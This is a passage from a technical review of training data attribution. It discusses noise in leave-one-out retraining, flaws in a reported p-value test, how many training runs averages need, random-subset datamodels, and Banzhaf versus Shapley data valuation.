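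To measure every combination of training and test image, they used two very small datasets: 150 MNIST training images of three digits with 900 test images, and 500 CIFAR-10 training images with 500 test images. They trained ten times on the full dataset and then, for each training image, ten times with that image's loss set to zero. They kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs of each run, which gave them 50 models trained with each image and 50 trained without it. Some experiments varied the starting weights, and others varied only the composition of the batches.

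For each of the 135,000 MNIST pairs and 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a mean effect at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. The table gives the averages over all pairs.

| Data | Network | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images | Small convolutional | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 |
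| MNIST, 150 images | Small convolutional | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Small convolutional | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Small convolutional | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 |
| MNIST, 150 images | Vision transformer | Batch order | 0.786 | 0.369 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often hides the true effect, that starting weights add more noise than batch order, and that attributions are less reliable in more complex models. In most experiments they also found a minority of pairs with low p-values, and recommend using attribution only for such low-noise pairs.

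In the main experiment, none of the tested methods gave mean scores that correlated with the mean leave-one-out effects. However, for every method except the gradient cosine, the standard deviations of the scores correlated with those of the leave-one-out effects. Gradient scores from several models might therefore be a low-compute way to find the pairs where retraining results vary most, even when the scores themselves are wrong.

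### What the p-values can support

A p-value depends on the number of runs, so it does not measure noise. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.02 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 between independent pairs of runs. Four pairs give a p-value of about 0.7, a hundred give about 0.05, and four hundred give less than 0.001, even though a single run is equally unreliable in all three cases.

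The same thing happens in Nguyen and colleagues' own results, where the average p-value falls as they include more checkpoints from the same ten runs. They describe this as increased stability. The CIFAR-10 result for batch order is 0.487 in the main comparison but 0.623 in a later comparison of network sizes. The later table's caption suggests that 0.623 leaves out the extra checkpoints, which would explain the difference, but the appendix labels the same number as including them.

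The printed test has another problem. With $T$ models in each group, it computes

$$t = \frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/T^2}}$$

up to sign. Here $\bar\tau$ is the mean effect, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the loss difference over all $T^2$ ways of matching a model trained without the image to one trained with it. The formula treats these $T^2$ matches as independent measurements, although they come from only $2T$ models. It would be the same mistake to treat the sixteen possible pairs in the earlier eight-run example as sixteen separate experiments.

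With $T=50$, the formula's standard error is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}/50$. If all 50 models in each group were independent, the correct value would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/50}$, about 7 times as large. But each group comes from only ten training runs. If the five checkpoints from each run are nearly identical, the correct value is close to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/10}$, about 16 times the formula's value.

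An error of this size would make the test nearly useless for finding real effects. If no image had any effect and the two groups of models were independent, the formula would still put roughly 78–90% of pairs below 0.05, with an average p-value of about 0.04 to 0.09. The MNIST result of 0.025 is not far below that range, so it only weakly supports the paper's statement that almost every training image consistently influences every test image. By this formula, a pair with a p-value of 0.025 has a standard deviation about 22 times its mean effect.

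The other reported averages are much too high for this error to explain fully. The p-values from a correct test average 0.5 when there are no effects and less when there are some, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 mean that something made the p-values too large. One possible cause is pairing. In the experiments with varied starting weights, each model trained without an image began from the same weights as a model trained with it, so their losses may rise and fall together, which the formula ignores. To explain the averages, the correlation between paired losses would have to exceed 0.99, which is conceivable in such short training (about 75 updates on MNIST). Alternatively, the code may compute something other than the printed formula. Checking the published code should settle this, and is worth doing before reusing the p-values.

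The conclusion that single-image effects are hard to detect still holds. Correcting the standard error would only raise the p-values, so the mistake cannot explain the large ones. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's near-zero correlations for leave-one-out retraining also support this conclusion, and they don't rely on p-values. But if pairing explains the high averages, a paired test on the same models might detect effects that this test missed.

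The greater noise from starting weights also looks real on MNIST, where both experiments used the same number of models and the same test. This gap may be specific to short training, because in longer runs, such as Jordan's, even tiny differences have time to grow. Fixing the starting weights also changes what is measured, because the result is then the average effect for one starting point.

The evidence on model complexity is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of weights added to a pretrained vision transformer, but they trained the convolutional networks from scratch. The transformer's p-value of 0.786 could reflect smaller effects as easily as more noise. A three-layer convolutional network had a p-value of 0.370 on MNIST, which they attribute to batch order in one table and to starting weights in another. If it came from starting weights, it should be compared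 with 0.331 for the smaller network, and complexity made little difference.

The low-noise pairs need to be retested, for example by training ten more models per group and checking whether the same pairs pass again. Even a correct test at the 0.05 level would select about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs by chance if no image had any effect. Reporting each pair's mean and standard deviation would also be more informative, because their ratio does not systematically change with the number of runs.

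### When a new seed does not mean a new model

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report that their top-ranked training samples remain highly consistent across random seeds, which seems to contradict the earlier results. Their method scores a training sample by its effect on one component of a language model, such as an attention head. They mainly study induction heads, which raise the probability of "B" when "A" reappears in a text that has contained "A B". For each head, they apply an influence function to its weights alone and measure its behaviour on artificial sequences of repeated random tokens.

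Their seed test addresses "incidental randomness in the pipeline". The scoring pipeline has random parts, including the artificial sequences and the samples used to estimate curvature. They most likely scored the same trained model several times, since their description of the test mentions no retraining, and their retraining experiments elsewhere keep the original seeds and data order of the Pythia language models.

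On that reading, the two findings do not conflict. Chen, Luo and Pan show that their method gives repeatable rankings for a given model, while Karthikeyan and Søgaard, and Nguyen and colleagues, show that scores can change when the model itself changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead uses "seed" to mean the choice of 2,000 evaluation prompts. How closely its results agreed between samples of prompts depended on the statistic used. The fitted vectors of 75 feature weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but pairs of samples shared two to four of their five top-ranked features.

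Rankings for induction heads might still change less with retraining than rankings for a single image, because the measured output averages over many sequences and so should be less noisy than the loss on one query. There is also some evidence from separately trained models. Chen, Luo and Pan extracted text patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for a 14-million-parameter model and generated new training text from them. Adding this text to the training of three larger models raised their induction scores by about 10–16%. This suggests that the same kind of text helps different models, but the experiment did not test whether the same individual samples would rank highest.

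Testing that would mean training the 14-million-parameter model from several seeds and scoring the same samples each time. The head at a given position may not become an induction head in every run, so one would have to identify each model's induction head by its behaviour. Chen, Luo and Pan selected the top 100,000 of 1,024,000 samples for this model, so two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top samples by chance.

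## Working out how many runs an average needs

In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment, averaging over 20 models made TracIn's rankings more stable but left leave-one-out retraining almost as noisy as before. A short calculation using the variance between runs and the size of the effect to be detected can often predict which will happen.

### Independent and correlated runs

Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_R$ be the same quantity from $R$ runs, either a measured output or an attribution score, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and dividing the sum by $R$ divides its variance by $R^2$:

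$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{R^2}\Big[\sum_r \mathrm{Var}(Y_r) + \sum_{r\neq s}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_r,Y_s)\Big]$$

For independent runs, the covariances are zero, so the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/R$. The standard error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Jordan's difficult CIFAR-10 image, which 36.2% of networks classified correctly, has a standard deviation of about 0.48 between runs. With 100 runs, the standard error of that percentage would be nearly five points, and reducing it to one point would take about 2,300 runs.

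If every pair of runs has the same correlation $\rho$, there are $R(R-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(R-1)\rho]}{R}$$

*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) uses this formula for cross-validation, where the results from different splits of one dataset are correlated. As $R$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.3$, averaging ten runs reduces the variance as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones, and adding more runs can't raise that figure above about 3.3.

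Runs become correlated in this way when they share a random choice, such as the same starting weights. Their average then converges to the mean for those weights. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) describes the same problem in benchmarking. Averaging 20 training runs on one fixed split of the data reduces the error specific to each run, but not the error they all share from that split. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible. They found that doing so brought a low-compute estimate of average performance closer to the ideal estimate, which needs 51 times as much compute. For expected influence, this means changing every seed in every run.

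### Several checkpoints from each run

People often try to save on training by taking several checkpoints from each run. Suppose the score from checkpoint $k$ of run $r$ is

$$Y_{rk} = \mu + b_r + w_{rk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $b_r$ is a deviation shared by the whole run, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $w_{rk}$ is a deviation specific to the checkpoint, with variance $\sigma_w^2$. If all these deviations are independent of one another, the average over $R$ runs with $K$ checkpoints each has variance

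$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{RK}$$

Extra checkpoints reduce only the part of the variance that contains $\sigma_w^2$. If the between-run variance is 4 and the within-run variance is 1, averaging ten checkpoints of one run gives a variance of $4 + 1/10 = 4.1$, while averaging one checkpoint from each of ten runs gives $(4+1)/10 = 0.5$. Both averages use ten models, but the first has about eight times the variance. Taking ten checkpoints from each of the ten runs lowers the variance only from 0.5 to 0.41.

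The independence assumption is optimistic. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their deviations will usually be similar too, and the within-run part then shrinks more slowly than $1/K$. The formula also assumes that all the checkpoints have the same mean, which is unlikely if some come from early in training.

The spread among one run's checkpoints is also a poor guide to the error. In the example, it reflects only the within-run variance of 1, so someone who treated the ten checkpoints as ten runs would report a standard error of $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.32, when the true value is $\sqrt{4.1}$, or 2.02. Treating checkpoints pooled from many runs as independent also understates the error, but by less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies repeated tests of language models on coding problems, gives the correction for grouped results. Treating them as independent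 makes confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}$, where $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$ is the correlation between results from the same group. With $\rho = 0.8$ and ten checkpoints per run, as in the example, the factor is about 2.9.

The same algebra covers any repetition that reuses a trained model, such as redrawing random projections. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) apply it to methods that try to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model. They trained 75 image classifiers in each setting and ran each method ten times on each classifier. For one method, UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between repeats on the same model. Ten repeats on a single model would therefore reduce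 the total variance only from about 61 to 41.

Repeats can still be worth having when they need little compute. Let a training run cost $c_t$ and each scored checkpoint $c_s$. For a fixed budget, minimising the variance gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_s}}$$

which is the rule that Lanyon and colleagues give for unlearning, before rounding. If training costs 100 times as much as scoring, the variances of 4 and 1 give $K = 5$. Five checkpoints per run then reduce the variance by about 13% compared with spending the same budget on runs with one checkpoint each. That is worth taking if the checkpoints already exist, but it cannot replace further runs.

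### The noise-to-signal ratio and a run budget

To plan a leave-one-out experiment, one also needs to know how large the effects are. Suppose an effect has size $\delta$, and one trains $R$ independent models in each arm, meaning $R$ with the example and $R$ without it. The difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/R$, so its standard error equals the effect when

$$R = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

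When the standard error equals the size of the effect, the estimate has the right sign about 84% of the time, if the errors are normally distributed. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The difficulty is that $\delta$ is unknown before the experiment. One way round this is to measure how much the output changes when a large share of the data changes, and work backwards to single examples. Vary and colleagues define the noise-to-signal ratio as

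$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the training noise and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the average output $F(S)$ over random training subsets $S$. Their median over queries was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical query, then, the choice of which 25,000 images to train on accounts for only about 23% of the variance in a single run's output, and chance accounts for the rest.

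Now assume that effects add up, so that $F(S)$ is a constant plus the sum of the effects $a_i$ of the examples in $S$. Whether a given example is in a random half is like a coin flip, which has variance 1/4. If the effects average out to about zero and their root-mean-square size is $\delta$, all $n$ examples together give

$$\sigma_F^2 \approx \frac{n\delta^2}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^2 \approx \frac{4\sigma_F^2}{n}$$

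Putting this into the formula for $R$ gives

$$R \approx \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2\, n}{4\sigma_F^2} = \frac{\lambda n}{2}$$

With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\lambda = 3.43$, that is about 86,000 runs per arm for one typical image. Doing the same for every image would take over four billion runs, even if all the comparisons shared the same full-data models. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation $s$ takes on the order of $1/s^2$ models, and estimating the effects of all $n$ training examples takes on the order of $n/s^2$.

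Measuring the effect of removing $g$ random examples at once takes far fewer runs than measuring the effect of removing one. The individual effects partly cancel, but the squared size of their total still grows in proportion to $g$, so the number of runs needed per arm falls to $\lambda n/(2g)$. For 500 random images, this is about 170.

The calculation for random images assumes that the signs are mixed. If the effects in a group share a sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the total grows in proportion to $g$ itself. Even a slight tendency towards one sign makes a large difference to the total.

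| What one removes | Runs per arm until the standard error equals the effect |
|---|---|
| One typical image | 86,000 |
| One image with ten times the typical effect | 860 |
| 500 random images, effects averaging zero | 170 |
| 500 images whose effects average a tenth of the typical size, in one direction | 29 |
| 500 images with typical effects, all in one direction | 1 |

A group chosen for its content, such as all the photographs of deer in snow, may be close to the bottom of this table. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a coherent group often has more influence than the sum of its members' separate effects. When it does, the additive model overstates the number of runs needed. But a group's effects can also cancel almost exactly, and then no realistic number of runs will detect the total.

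The other weak point is that $\lambda$ comes from models trained on half the data, while leave-one-out retraining removes an image from the full set. One image among 50,000 probably matters less than one among 25,000. If its effect is half as large and the noise is unchanged, the estimate of 86,000 runs rises to about 343,000, and the estimate of 170 rises to nearly 700. If the noise variance also halves, both estimates only double. For full-data models, the noise is easy to measure, but the size of the effects is much harder to establish.

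These are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates and depend strongly on the task. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on a pool of 50,000 question–sentence pairs, the median $\lambda$ was 0.19. At that value, a typical single example would need about 4,750 runs per arm. Paired retraining multiplies these estimates by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between paired outputs.

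### Do influence functions fail, or is leave-one-out too noisy?

This arithmetic bears on an old dispute about whether influence functions are accurate in deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining on networks of increasing size. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation between the two fell from 0.87 in a convolutional network with 2,600 weights to 0.22 in a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they tested two images and found correlations below 0.15. They concluded that influence functions are often wrong in deep networks, partly because deeper networks have sharper curvature, which makes the linear approximation worse.

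They also had doubts about their ground truth. To save compute, they continued training the finished model without the chosen example instead of retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, two more epochs on the full dataset lowered one test image's loss by 0.679, and they suspected that changes like this could outweigh the effect of removing one image. (Such changes would lower a correlation only if they differed between retrainings.) They suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

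In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the smaller experiments, on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, 50 times. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation and attribute the earlier trend to a lack of statistical testing. The correlations did fall sharply in their larger networks. But even in a small MNIST network, where the correlation stayed high, the test loss jumped during continued training, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the comparison would measure the effect of moving to a different solution as well as the effect of removing the example.

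Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". In their view, an attribution method should predict how the distribution of trained models changes. When training is noisy, they expect even a method that does this well to have a low correlation with individual retrained models.

They tested this on the UCI Concrete data, where the task is to predict the strength of concrete from eight inputs, such as its ingredients and age. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and trained for 580 steps. They removed single examples, retrained with many seeds, and compared the outputs on one fixed query with the predictions of unrolled differentiation, which, like MAGIC, follows derivatives back through training. The correlation was close to zero on individual runs. When they averaged the actual and predicted outputs over seeds before comparing them,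 the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of them. The full-data and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on pairing runs by seed.

The experiment shows that a method can predict the average well even when its predictions have near-zero correlation with single runs. Anyone who had stopped at one run per removed example would have rejected a method that works in this setting. Hundreds of runs per removed example were feasible because the network has only about 34,000 weights, the dataset is small and each run is short.

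The experiment cannot show that influence functions work in large classifiers. It used unrolled differentiation, so it supports influence functions only indirectly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, on the same data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale is also impractical. Under the additive model for CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.005 with single independent retrainings for random images, and reaching 0.9 would require averaging roughly 180,000 runs per image.

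Noise doesn't explain all of the earlier failures either. In the Iris experiments, Basu and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step and started each retraining from the trained weights, which left almost no randomness. Yet the correlation was only 0.51 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), compared with 0.97 with it. They could not invert the unpenalised network's Hessian without adding damping, so the formula itself is the more likely cause. In a small MNIST network, however, the correlations were high for the 100 top-scoring training images and much lower for images with ordinary scores, as we would expect if the ordinary images had smaller effects but similar noise.

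A low leave-one-out correlation is evidence against a method only if the experiment had enough runs to detect the effect of removing one example. Experiments on large networks almost never have enough, so leave-one-out results don't settle how accurate influence functions are for single examples in those networks.

### What averaging leaves untouched

More runs reduce noise, but they do not correct a method that is wrong on average. If a score has bias $B$ and variance $\sigma^2$ between runs, the mean squared error of an average over $R$ independent runs is

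$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

Suppose the true effect is 0.02, and a method's scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. The bias is then 0.03. Averaging about 11 runs reduces the noise to the same size as the bias, which gives a typical error of about 0.042. Averaging 100 runs reduces the error to 0.032, and 1,000 runs to 0.030. More runs can't reduce it further because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

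Averages can also mislead when training outcomes fall into distinct clusters. Suppose that on some query 70% of runs end with a loss near 0.1 and 30% with a loss near 2.1, and that removing an example raises the share of bad runs to 35%. The mean loss rises from 0.7 to 0.8, though no model has a loss near either value. Removing the example makes a bad outcome more likely rather than making every model slightly worse. The variance formula still holds, and it gives about 175 runs per arm for the standard error to fall to 0.1, the size of the difference, but even a precise estimate of that difference would not reveal the clusters.

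A small set of runs can easily miss a cluster. If 2% of runs end up in one, there is about a 67% chance that 20 runs will include none of them, and both the mean and the standard error will then look better than they should. Plotting the individual outputs before averaging them takes almost no effort and will show any cluster that the runs have reached.

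## Estimating influence by retraining on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining uses most of its runs to test one example each. A more efficient design trains each model on a different random subset. If each subset is half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, every run gives a little information about the influence of all 50,000, because each image is either included or left out.

To estimate the influence of example $i$ on a query, one averages the measured output $Y_r$ over the runs whose subset $S_r$ included the example, and subtracts the average over the runs whose subset did not:

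$$\hat a_i = \operatorname{mean}\{Y_r : i \in S_r\} - \operatorname{mean}\{Y_r : i \notin S_r\}$$

The influence estimate is the mean output of the runs trained with the example minus the mean output of the runs trained without it, so a positive value means that the example raises the output. If every run also uses new seeds, each mean averages over both the other training data and the training noise. The difference then estimates the example's expected influence, but only for training sets of the subset's size.

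Suppose we have four training examples, A, B, C and D, and train one model on each of the six possible pairs. The models' outputs are 5 for AB, 4 for AC, 6 for AD, 1 for BC, 3 for BD and 2 for CD.

| Example | Mean with it | Mean without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 2.00 | +3.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| C | 2.33 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| D | 3.67 | 3.33 | +0.33 |

All six runs contribute to all four estimates. The differences add up to zero because the subsets have a fixed size. Leaving out one example makes room for another, so each difference compares an example with the average of the others. Using an independent coin flip to decide whether to include each example avoids this.

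Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this estimator to study whether image classifiers benefit from memorising unusual training images. They measured whether the model classified an image correctly. They trained 4,000 models for each of MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training data. Each CIFAR-100 training image was therefore in the training subsets of about 2,800 models and absent from those of about 1,200, so its estimated effect on the probability of a correct answer has a standard error of at most 0.017.

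They looked for memorised training images that raised this probability by at least 0.15 for a test image of the same class. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, and the two images in a pair usually looked alike. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. This agreement is far better than Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for leave-one-out rankings, but it covers only the largest effects.

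### A run budget for all the effects at once

The additive model used earlier for leave-one-out retraining also gives a budget for random halves. For any one image, the choice of the other images acts as noise, in addition to the training noise. The variance of a single output is therefore $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 = (1+\lambda)\sigma_F^2$, where $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. With $R$ runs, about half include the image, so

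$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_i) \approx (1+\lambda)\,\sigma_F^2\left(\frac{2}{R}+\frac{2}{R}\right) = \frac{4(1+\lambda)\,\sigma_F^2}{R}$$

The typical squared effect is $4\sigma_F^2/n$, and the two are equal when

$$R = (1+\lambda)\,n$$

For CIFAR-10, with $\lambda = 3.43$, this requires about 220,000 runs for all 50,000 images. Separate leave-one-out estimates would need over four billion runs, almost 20,000 times as many, to reach the same precision relative to effect size. For the BERT task, with $\lambda = 0.19$, random-subset retraining requires about 60,000 runs. Further queries need no more training, because the same models can be run on them.

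An image with ten times the typical effect needs a hundredth as many runs, about 2,200 on CIFAR-10. This is why Feldman and Zhang could find large effects with a few thousand models. Using subsets of 70% of the data instead of half made little difference to the number of runs they needed. If each subset holds a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the variance is proportional to $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, so 70% subsets need about 19% more runs than halves, if the outputs vary equally.

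### When regression improves on the simple difference

The simple difference treats the other images as noise, although we know exactly which images each subset contained. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used that information by fitting all the effects together. Their datamodel predicts a query's output as a constant plus one weight for each training example in the subset:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(Y_r - \theta_0 - \sum_{i\in S_r}\theta_i\Big)^2 + \kappa\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

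The last term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. Its strength $\kappa$ is chosen by testing on held-out models. The measured output $Y_r$ is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds each on one GPU. They also trained 1.5 million on 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. For new random halves, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of 100 models trained on each half. This correlation pools many test images, so differences in their difficulty raise it, but the relationship was also close to linear for the individual images they plotted.

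How much regression helps depends on the number of runs. Without a penalty, and with additive effects, the variance of each weight is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_i) \approx \frac{4\lambda\,\sigma_F^2}{R-n}$$

With regression, the other examples no longer count as noise, which replaces $1+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ in the variance, but fitting $n$ weights uses up $n$ runs. The variance is therefore smaller than that of the simple difference only when $R > (1+\lambda)n$, the same number of runs as before. With very many runs, regression removes $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the simple difference's variance. This is about 23% for CIFAR-10 but 84% for the BERT task, where most of the variation comes from the choice of data.

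*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) provides a check on these formulas from a related problem, measuring how much each input feature affects a prediction. The model is already trained, so there is no training noise and $\lambda = 0$. With $R = 20n$, the formula for the simple difference predicts a relative squared error of $n/R = 0.05$. Across eight datasets, the simple difference had a median error between 0.037 and 0.055, while regression's was at most 0.0012.

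If only a few examples matter, adding a penalty to the regression can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that when only $k$ of the $n$ examples have any effect, LASSO needs a number of runs that grows as $k\log n$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, penalised regression with 10,000 models predicted new outputs better than unpenalised regression with 300,000.

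| Estimator, from 100,000 CIFAR-10 models | Measured output | Rank correlation with outputs on new subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | Correct or wrong | 0.053 |
| Simple difference | Margin | 0.213 |
| LASSO | Margin | 0.320 |

The choice of measured output mattered at least as much as the choice of estimator. These correlations look low partly because of training noise. At $\lambda = 3.43$, even a perfect prediction of the average output would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the outputs of single runs.

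LASSO also introduces bias, since it shrinks the weights it keeps and sets the rest to zero. An example with zero weight may therefore still have influence. A linear fit also cannot capture effects that depend on which other examples are present. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate how well the best linear datamodel could fit without fitting it.

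### Replacing some of the retraining

Hundreds of thousands of runs are feasible when each takes 17 seconds, but not for a large language model. Feldman and Zhang cut the training time by a factor of 720 by retraining only the last layer, but found only 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100 instead of 18,099. TRAK instead uses gradients from a small number of trained models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that TRAK is comparable in quality to datamodels and takes much less compute.

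*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps one language model fixed and simulates training on each random subset. For each subset, it learns a small correction, computed from the model's internal activations, that improves predictions on that subset and changes other predictions as little as possible. It then measures how each correction changes the loss on a query, and uses LASSO to recover the effects of individual examples. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples. On language-model pretraining, *STRIDE* had the highest LDS of the methods compared and was over 12 times faster than the strongest baselines. But all the corrections start from the same trained model, so averaging over them does not average over training noise.

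Other recent methods predict the results for some subsets without training on them. In *DUPRE* (2025), the data came from eight owners, and the scores computed from predicted performance had a correlation of 0.98 with those computed from actual performance on CIFAR-10. Eight owners have only 256 possible subsets, which makes this much easier than scoring 50,000 images. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits non-linear datamodels to 12 groups of examples. After 160 retrained subsets, its three top-scoring groups matched the three that the task required 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a quadratic regression. With fewer retrained subsets, other regressions sometimes did better.

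### Data Banzhaf and stable rankings

Influence can also be averaged over subsets other than random halves. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, asked which weighting of subsets keeps the ranking of examples most stable when training is noisy. They score an example by its effect on a model's performance $U(S)$, usually the validation accuracy after training on $S$. The marginal contribution of example $i$ to a subset $S$ is $U(S\cup i)-U(S)$. Leave-one-out retraining uses only the example's contribution to the rest of the dataset, while two scores from game theory also average over smaller subsets.

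The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight:

$$\phi_{\text{Shap}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\not\ni i\\ |S|=k}}\big[U(S\cup i)-U(S)\big]$$

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

$$\phi_{\text{Banz}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[U(S\cup i)-U(S)\big]$$

Suppose a training set has three identical images, and performance is 1 if a model trains on at least one of them and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out effect of each image is 0, because two copies remain. Each image's Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

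Most subsets of a large dataset contain close to half of it, so an example's Banzhaf value is essentially the average effect of adding it to about half the data. If a coin flip decides whether each example is included, the simple difference between the average outputs with and without an example estimates this value. Wang and Jia also point out that a datamodel fitted to such subsets without a penalty gives the Banzhaf value.

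Wang and Jia compare weightings by their safety margin. They treat the performances of all $2^n$ subsets as one vector, and suppose that example $i$ contributes at least $\tau$ more than example $j$, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the length of the smallest change to the vector that could reverse the order of two such examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any score in a broad family that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out. Its margin is $2^{n/2-1}$ times that of leave-one-out. For ten examples, this is a factor of 16, compared with 5.8 for the Shapley value. Equal weights prevent a small change in the performance of one heavily weighted subset from having a large effect on the ranking.

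The exponential factor exaggerates the practical benefit. If every entry has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise vector has length about $\sigma 2^{n/2}$, which grows just as fast as the margin. The theorem also concerns the worst possible noise, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and it applies to a table of all $2^n$ performances, which nobody can compute for a real dataset.

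Their experiments are more informative. They scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs with different seeds. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. When they used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, although some differences were small.

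The results for finding mislabelled data were less clear. The Banzhaf value came first on only six of the 13 datasets, although Wang and Jia describe it as the best overall. Its average F1 score (which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged) was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the Shapley value.

### Later replies to Data Banzhaf

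Li and Yu directly challenged this in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*. They include each of the other examples with probability $w$ instead of always one half. At $w=0.5$ this is the ordinary Banzhaf value, and at $w=1$ it is leave-one-out. The simple difference works for any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. Under a simplified model of training noise, they prove that the most robust score is always in this family, but the best $w$ depends on the noise.

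On 20 datasets with ten seeds each, the most stable $w$ ranged from 0 to 0.85, and the ordinary Banzhaf value was the most stable on only one. This comparison favours the new family somewhat, because the best of 21 values of $w$ was chosen after seeing the results. A stable score can also be uninformative. At $w=0$, the score measures only what happens when a model trains on the scored example alone.

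The ordinary Banzhaf value was still far more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.97 compared with 0.00 to 0.33. Part of this gap may come from the estimators. Li and Yu gave each score 400,000 evaluations, but only the estimator for the Banzhaf family uses every evaluation for every example. Setting $w=0.05$ worked best for finding wrong labels on 13 datasets, so very small subsets can be more useful for that task than subsets of half the data.

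*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested a different kind of change, replacing one measure of performance with another, and found that the Banzhaf value was very often the most robust.

### Effects at half the data and at full size

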